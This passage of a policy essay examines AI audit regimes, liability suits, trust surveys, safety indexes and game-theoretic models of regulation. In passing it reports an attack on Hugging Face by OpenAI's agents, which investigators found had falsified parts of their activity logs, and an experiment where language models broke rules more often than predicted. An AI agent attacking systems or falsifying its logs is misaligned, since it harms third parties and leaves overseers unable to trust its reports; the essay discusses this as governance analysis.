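Of these regimes, only Illinois's law requires every large frontier developer to have a regular outside audit.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's high-risk rules cover uses of AI such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment postponed most of them to December 2027. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026.

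The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay also disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. An employer can use poorly tested hiring software for another 16 months without breaching these rules, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

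Once the rules take effect, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess themselves. They will check their own quality controls and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration that the system complies, and attach the CE mark that the EU uses for many products. An outside body must take part mainly when the provider of a biometric system has not fully applied the EU's technical standards, or when a product, such as a medical device, already needs an outside check under other laws. The 2020 white paper had proposed a larger role for independent testers.

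Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than an outside audit, and the provider knows its system best. The European Commission estimates that complying adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The threat of a fine for supplying false information gives some protection against dishonesty, but the authority needs a reason to look before it demands the documents. A provider that has convinced itself its tests were adequate will sign the declaration in good faith, and the documents may go unread outside the company until someone is harmed.

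The provider also makes the first decision about whether the rules apply. It can conclude that a system on the high-risk list is exempt, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. A business that buys a general-purpose system and adapts it to a high-risk use, such as a chatbot adapted to rank job applicants, takes on the provider's duties.

For general-purpose models, the Act doesn't require an outside audit either. A voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. None of the three American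 state laws in the table gives officials a comparable power to take a model off the market.

### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires developers to hire an auditor if they train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers choose their own auditor, but it must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

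The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. The developer must publish a framework that covers several topics, including how it decides that a model is too dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the developer sets its own danger thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and pass. If a company claimed that a model's cyber safeguards had held, the auditor would have to check that the company had carried out the tests it promised, but would not have to test the safeguards itself by attacking them.

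Within these limits, the access rules are good. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain the methods used, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

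Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, a developer can be fined for having no audit, but an unfavourable finding is not in itself a violation. Failing to follow the company's own framework is a violation, so a critical report would help the attorney general find violations. The attorney general is entitled to the report only in redacted form, but the company has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, which makes it harder to withhold an embarrassing passage by claiming secrecy.

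The maximum fine for a first violation is no higher than the likely cost of a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might lose no money. A company that skipped audits repeatedly would risk $3 million each time and a good deal of bad publicity.

The May text also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives legal force to claims that developers now make voluntarily. But it may also encourage vagueness, because a company's lawyers will prefer statements that nobody can prove false.

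### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, bring in independent auditors and have a board committee review progress. The president called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

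The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, as the White House says only that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

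As Stan points out, the accord doesn't say when an auditor must finish the audit. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and meet the deadline without anyone having examined a model. The dates are still useful, because outsiders can check in January whether each company has named an auditor and ask what the auditor is allowed to see.

A public promise can also have legal effects that the accord does not mention. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception. It usually starts by ordering the company to stop, and can seek heavy fines if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. It is uncertain whether the agency would pursue an AI company over the accord. Duball notes that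 the president did not include the agency when he listed those that would deal with misuse of AI.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since 2023, and its experience offers evidence of what companies do when enforcement is weak. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and employees seeking promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

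The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and of different racial and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, women have an "impact ratio" of 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio and imposes no direct penalty for bias, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. But a rejected applicant might use the result as evidence in a discrimination case, which gives an employer with a bad audit a reason to keep it private.

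In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs is exempt because the city's rules cover software only if it plays a dominant part in the decision. An employer that says its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than an interview can conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

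The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, about three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

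Waiting for complaints was unlikely to expose violations, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about, and an employer that ignores the law will probably not send them a notice. Larger fines alone wouldn't have solved this problem, since the city would still have had to detect the violations. The law already allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use counts separately. A year of daily use could therefore cost an employer more than $500,000.

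Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, so a company can't escape it by changing how its staff use a score. The duty also applies to only a handful of well-known companies, so a missing report will be easy to notice. The EU's high-risk rules are closer to New York City's, because thousands of providers will first decide for themselves whether the rules cover them. National authorities that wait for complaints could repeat the city's mistake.

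### Courts after the event

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. California sued even though it believes the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

OpenAI's internal records matter because of the word "foreseeable." The outside investigators did not examine the warnings OpenAI had received, but a court can order the company to hand over its records and make its managers answer questions under oath. According to Duball, the New York Times has already seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and reported that staff concerns about security had gone unheeded months before the attack. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

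OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack under California's computer-crime law. The company will find it hard to blame the agents, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted on its own.

Lawsuits can also influence companies that are not yet in court. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a warning gives investors a reason to ask about safeguards and audits before they buy.

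But courts are a poor substitute for inspection. California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, but a person who took bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with the harm. And if a catastrophe killed thousands of people, damages would come too late and might exceed everything the developer owned.

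### Bills that would put evaluators inside companies

Members of Congress and California legislators have proposed bills for earlier and more thorough checks. None had become law by early December 2026, and each could still change or fail.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act had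 a Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once.

In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December. The bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and would require developers to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) gives her main reason, which is that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from companies' voluntary reports. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing and falls below the $500 million revenue threshold in the current state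 laws.

Under one California bill, the state's emergency office could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A second bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures. This resembles the compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use.

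A different federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could undo much of this. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

The bills differ on who should do the checking. Supporters of private auditors under public supervision point first to the shortage of skilled people. Private firms can pay more than a government agency and hire faster, and several firms can specialise in different risks. They also have a reputation to lose. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition makes this argument in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, its case for licensed private auditors. However, Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite the risk to its reputation.

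*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, defends a related division of labour. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they should design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper presents this as a way to learn about the risks before writing detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasons to be cautious about fixing technical standards in law, but neither requires the checkers to be private.

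The contributors' careers show how few people can do this work. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. An agency that wants experienced inspectors will have to recruit from the same small group as the companies it inspects.

The main argument for government inspectors is that they don't need the developer's business, whereas a private auditor who writes a harsh report may lose a client. Inspectors can also act on what they find. US Department of Agriculture inspectors work inside slaughterhouses, which can't legally operate without them, and they can stop production if they see contamination. Government staff can also use classified information that officials would not give to a private firm, such as how weapons work.

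But public employment doesn't guarantee good inspections. New York City's department had no client to please, yet it found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17. A government may also want a powerful model for its own army or intelligence services, and its inspectors could come under pressure to approve it.

Who selects the evaluators, and who can act on their findings, probably matters more than who employs them. The Gujarat reform kept private auditors but took the choice of auditor away from the plants. AB 1 would likewise take the choice of evaluator away from AI developers, and it would give the state power to respond to the findings. A workable system could therefore have the state assign private specialists and keep a smaller public team to repeat some of their tests and handle classified work. This would need fewer civil servants than full government inspection, but the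 state would still need some experts of its own to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

### Where the public comes in

Most of these rules let the public read a published framework or a redacted audit report but give them little say in what auditors examine or what level of risk is acceptable. These decisions depend partly on values. An expert can estimate how often hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, but has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable.

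The public's simplest power is the right to complain. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who believes that a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority. People subject to certain decisions based on high-risk systems will also be able to demand an explanation. The Illinois bill lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the state does not have to review their reports, as it does those from developers. New York City's experience suggests that such rights achieve little unless people know that a system has affected them and can easily find the right office.

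Governments also consult the public before writing rules. Companies and professional advocates are usually better placed to respond than the people a system will be used to evaluate. During New York City's consultations, civil liberties groups said the city's definition of hiring software was too narrow. The city kept a narrow definition, which later made null compliance possible.

Citizens' panels try to correct this imbalance by recruiting ordinary people, giving them time and expert evidence, and asking for a considered view. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, held two citizens' juries on whether AI systems should explain their decisions. The jurors cared more about accuracy than explanation when a system diagnosed a stroke, but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator used their views in its 2020 guidance,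 where it tells organisations to fit an explanation to its setting. The juries seem to have had a real influence on the guidance, but not on whether anyone could use a particular system.

AI companies have run similar exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic, which had chosen the question and was free to ignore the answers, trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. In 2024 it added one of them, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the list it used to train Claude.

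Affected people had a more direct role in Amsterdam, where the city wanted software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for fraud. A council that included welfare recipients and their advocates objected to the plan before the trial, but the city went ahead with it in 2023. The city abandoned the software after the trial showed that it treated some groups unfairly and worked no better than the city's staff. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported this in 2025.

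In another Dutch case, civil society groups, a trade union and two individuals sued the national government over SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to identify people who might commit welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. Under Illinois's AI law, by contrast, only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

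## Testing whether trust follows trustworthiness

Laws, audits and lawsuits may make developers more careful without changing whom the public trusts. An ecosystem of trust succeeds only if people rely on developers that deserve trust and avoid those that don't, so the level of public trust alone doesn't prove success or failure. A proper test compares how much people trust each developer with how that developer behaves.

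### When trust and conduct do not match

| | The developer is trustworthy | The developer is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Users benefit, and careful work pays | Users come to harm, and carelessness pays |
| **People do not trust it** | Users miss a benefit, and careful work earns nothing | Users avoid harm, and the developer has a reason to improve |

Suppose a clinic is considering software for detecting tumours in X-rays. If the clinic trusts a bad product, its doctors may stop looking closely and miss tumours they would once have found. They will also miss tumours if the clinic rejects a product that would have caught them. This second mistake attracts less attention because patients rarely learn about software their clinic did not buy.

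Trusting an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one are seldom equally harmful. If an unsafe system does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good, a buyer who cannot tell them apart should use one only if more than 90% of the systems on sale are safe. If the harm and the benefit are equal, as they might be for software that recommends films, the threshold falls to 50%. People can therefore be right to distrust medical chatbots even when most of these chatbots are safe.

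Averages can hide both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. If four of ten developers are trustworthy and the public trusts four, the totals match. But if the four it trusts are all untrustworthy, the public has misjudged eight of the ten.

### What surveys of trust measure

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of trust in AI, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those surveyed, 54% were wary of trusting AI systems, although 72% accepted their use. People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, its security or its effect on society. In advanced economies 39% trusted AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it independently.

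Some of the 54% described as "wary" were probably undecided rather than distrustful. The university's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, describes more than half of people as unwilling to trust AI, but for advanced economies the study itself describes the equivalent group as "unwilling or unsure".

People's use of AI suggests more trust than they express. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. If trust means being willing to rely on something that could fail, an employee who calls AI risky but pastes its answer unchecked into a report has trusted it.

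American polls in autumn 2026 found gloomier views. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Asked which political party would handle AI better, 39% said that neither could do a good job. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed development. People evidently want outside checks, but a developer would not necessarily gain their trust by passing one.

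The wording of a survey question affects how many people give positive or negative answers about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five US surveys that used random samples. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac's March question about AI's effect on daily life had no middle answer, and 55% expected more harm than good while 34% expected the opposite. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so the wording does not explain the overall result.

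The United States is not typical, though. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

Many of these questions are not about trustworthiness. A translator who believes that a developer is honest and its product excellent may worry about losing work because the product is so good. The questions also treat AI, or the people who run AI companies, as a single group, so someone who distrusts the industry would give the same answer whether or not one company had just passed a demanding audit. Even a question about one company would need to name a task, since a person might reasonably trust its chatbot to correct spelling but not to choose a dose of medicine.

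### How outsiders rate developers

Two indexes rate developers' conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table compares the results with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July. An A is worth 4.0 points and an A+ 4.3.

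| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

The seven companies rated both times averaged 1.40 in 2025 and 1.47 in 2026. The institute changed its indicators between editions, so this small rise is weak evidence of improvement. Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their preparations for keeping control of extremely capable AI. Three received a D or D+ and the other six failed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became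 too dangerous.

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute published only the averages, so readers cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, which let customers add their own safety controls.

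An index based mainly on public documents can also miss a serious problem. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, but by then only OpenAI had seen the early signs of the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers did find a related weakness, and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before widespread use began, instead of afterwards.

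The second index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports 2023 scores for ten companies against 100 criteria, with a high of 54. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 under revised criteria. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in 2024, while OpenAI gained one.

Companies' willingness to take part may also affect these scores. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their own models and the researchers wrote reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five Frontier Model Forum members it scored ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score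 but have little incentive to earn a high one.

Anthropic was one of these mid-ranking companies, yet it received the best grade for information sharing in the safety index. IBM, which came first for transparency, is not in the safety index. A buyer who wants to reward good conduct therefore has to decide which kind of conduct matters. Either index could help with that choice, but neither can replace an audit with access to confidential records.

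### Comparing opinion with conduct

American opinion does not seem to have followed these ratings. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years, while average transparency scores rose and fell.

Quinnipiac's polls allow another rough comparison. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the attack on Hugging Face, 53% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The question could not detect greater distrust among people who already expected harm, and respondents may not have seen a break-in at a software platform as relevant to their daily lives.

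These comparisons are weak because most people have probably never heard of either index and national opinion has many other causes. Still, nothing in the comparisons suggests that the public notices when developers become more or less open.

A better test would ask people how much they would rely on each of several named developers for a particular task, and compare the answers with audit findings. Researchers could then show new findings to a randomly chosen half of the participants and ask everyone again. If trust fell only for the developers with bad findings, and only among people who saw those findings, the trust would meet Jacovi and Miller's causal definition of warranted trust. Buyers for hospitals, banks and schools might be better participants than the general public, since they choose between developers and may read an audit summary.

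### What labels do to trust

In a 2023 edition of the Melbourne survey, covering 17 countries, three-quarters of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, an independent ethics board or certification. Experiments testing whether such safeguards increase trust have had more mixed results.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 about low-stakes and high-stakes situations in which an AI system might affect them. A certification label made participants more trusting and more willing to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, a label eased worries about privacy and data protection but did less to address worries about how well the system worked.

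The study shows that a label can raise trust, but not that the extra trust was warranted, because the situations were hypothetical and the label had no actual system behind it, good or bad. A worthless label with the same design might have raised trust just as much.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that seals of approval generally did not change people's trust in an AI system. A seal raised trust only among people who trusted the organisation that issued it. This is encouraging if people trust issuers for good reasons, such as a record of rejecting bad products, but less so if they simply recognise a famous name. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

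In an older experiment, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. They told participants how accurate the model was supposed to be, then showed them how often it was right. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how often people adopted the model's predictions, and seeing the model's results could change the effect of the stated figure. In this setting, experience could correct a misleading claim. Accurate scores also helped buyers in Erlei and colleagues' experiment.

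Such corrections depend on quick and clear feedback. A user learns within minutes that a spelling checker is poor, but may never learn that a developer stores people's conversations carelessly. For risks like the second, people have only the label to judge by, so they need to know whether it is a strong one.

The history of website privacy seals suggests that trust often will not follow trustworthiness. TRUSTe was a company whose seal told visitors that a website met its privacy standards. The economist Benjamin Edelman (2011) found that websites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The checks were so lax that untrustworthy sites could get the seal, and those sites had the most to gain from it. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out its promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006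 and 2013, something visitors could not have learned from the seal.

A lenient AI auditor could have the same effect, since passing its audit would be almost no evidence that a developer is trustworthy. Experimenters could test for this by showing people the same favourable conclusion from audits of different quality, such as three weeks of outside testing and a year with full access. If both raised trust equally, developers would have a good reason to buy the cheaper audit.

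### A game between users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary game to model how users, developers and regulators adapt to one another. Each user chooses whether to adopt an AI system, each developer chooses whether to build a safe or an unsafe one, and each regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules. People tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better, and occasionally try something new, so the model does not assume that anyone calculates perfectly.

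In the paper's example, developers and regulators each receive a payoff of 4 when a user adopts a system. Making the system safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer imposes a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the regulator's own payoff by another 0.5. A safe system is worth 4 to the user, and the table assumes that an unsafe one does equal harm.

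| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −4 | 4 | 4 |

If the regulator enforces the rules, a developer earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe. But the regulator always does better by not enforcing them. Without enforcement, developers earn 4 by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe, so they choose to be unsafe. Users then get −4 from adopting AI and 0 from avoiding it, so they avoid it. Regulators, developers and users all end with nothing, although all three could have gained. A larger penalty does not help because nobody imposes it.

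One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. In the example, the reward has to be greater than 1 to cover the costs of enforcement and punishment. But the reward can start a cycle in which regulators enforce the rules, developers become safe, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return. A study of private regulators by Bova and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found a similar weakness in rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe developers.

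The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that does not enforce the rules now gets 0 instead of 4, because its funding depends on adoption. One that does enforce them gets 3.5 if developers are safe and 3 if they are not. The regulator therefore does better by enforcing the rules, so developers do better by being safe, and users can adopt AI and get 4. Conditional trust protects users from bad products and gives the regulator a reason to enforce the rules.

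This works only when the regulator can afford to enforce the rules. In the paper's second example, enforcement costs 5, more than the regulator's funding of 4. The regulator would rather lose its users than enforce the rules, so cautious users stay away and trust collapses. Those users are worse off for staying away if even an unsafe system would have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend public investment in the ability to assess AI, and better information about which regulators are effective.

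### How many people need to check

In this version of the model, all users consider the regulator's reputation before adopting AI. Real users differ, so a small extension of the example assumes that some check the regulator's reputation and the rest adopt AI regardless. A regulator that stops enforcing the rules saves 0.5 but loses the funding that comes from users who check, which would be 4 if everyone did. When developers are safe, enforcement is therefore worthwhile for the regulator if more than one user in eight checks. Users who don't check get the same protection.

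That also makes it hard to keep users careful. If checking takes time and somebody else will do it, each user is tempted to stop. If too many stop, the regulator has no reason to enforce the rules. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study this problem by treating trust as a decision to check less often. They argue that earlier models, including the one by Alalawi and colleagues, confused trust with adoption.

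In the model, a user deals with the same developer many times. Some users never check, some always do, and some check every time until the developer has behaved well for long enough, then only occasionally. Over 100 uses, a person who checks the first ten and then about one in ten makes about 19 checks instead of 100. This reduction matters because constant checking takes a lot of effort and users copy whatever strategy works best for others.

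Bashir and colleagues found three possible long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, and safe AI that many people use. The third occurs only if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the cost of safety and it is practical for users to check at least some of the time. If users trust completely, meaning that they never check, developers can shift more and more risk onto them. By this definition, the employees who told the Melbourne researchers that they did not evaluate AI output were very trusting, even if they said they were wary.

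Most users can check a chatbot's answers, as when a lawyer looks up a case it cites, but they cannot check the developer itself, for example by inspecting its computer security. Audits can make checking the developer practical if users can find the auditor's conclusion quickly and know how much the audit covers.

Models like these show what follows from their assumptions, which makes them useful for identifying plans that would fail even in theory, such as raising fines without giving anyone a reason to impose them. They cannot show how common conditional trust is or what share of users would need to check in practice, because the researchers chose those numbers. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, users cannot choose between AI systems and developers cannot move to a more lenient country, and that it does not fully capture the race between companies. They call for tests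 against real behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the safety index, funded the workshop that produced their paper.

The results may also depend on how the players make decisions. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) used language models as the users, developers and regulators. They were less trusting and broke the rules more often than the mathematical model predicted, and conditional trust sometimes made cooperation worse. Language models are a doubtful substitute for people, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that conditional trust always helps.

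The model also assumes that users know how well the regulator is working and can refuse the product if the regulator is doing badly. Neither assumption held for New York City's law on hiring software. The state Comptroller's review of the city's weak enforcement appeared more than two years after enforcement began. Even if job applicants had known sooner, they could have avoided the software only by giving up their chance at the job.

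## Objections to making trust the goal

Even if an ecosystem of trust worked as designed, trust could be the wrong goal. Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine, that governments should aim for trustworthiness instead of trust, or that constant checking reduces trust. Political critics argue that talk of trust mainly helps sell AI, and that it distracts from the question of who decides what gets built.

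### Can anyone trust a machine?

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours could use it as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. It compares three philosophical accounts of trust and examines which of their requirements AI can meet.

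| Requirement | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other party will do something | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that it is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what it does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A particular motive | None | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

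A passenger may have confidence in a driverless car, believe that it drives well and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But if the car breaks down, Ryan thinks the passenger can only be disappointed, as with a broken lift. The car feels no goodwill towards the passenger, and nobody can hold it morally responsible. AI therefore satisfies only the rational account of trust, which Ryan thinks describes reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats women well only because he fears legal penalties. His female staff can predict that he will treat them well, but they do not trust him.

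The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To be trusted, something must be able to betray people, which requires motives or moral responsibility.
2. AI has neither.
3. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it, so a policy of promoting trust in AI rests on a mistake.

Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers and says nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it to keep records and courts can hold its owners to account. Her example is the driverless car, whose logs show after a crash what it perceived and why it acted. But such records are not always reliable. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs.

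One reply is that the first premise depends only on how trust is defined. If trust means willingness to rely on something that could let one down, people trust machines every day. The dispute is then about a word, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* proposes saying "reliable AI" instead. But the paper also identifies a loss that new wording would not repair, which is that a patient who relies on software for a diagnosis may give up a trusting relationship with a doctor, even if the software is more accurate.

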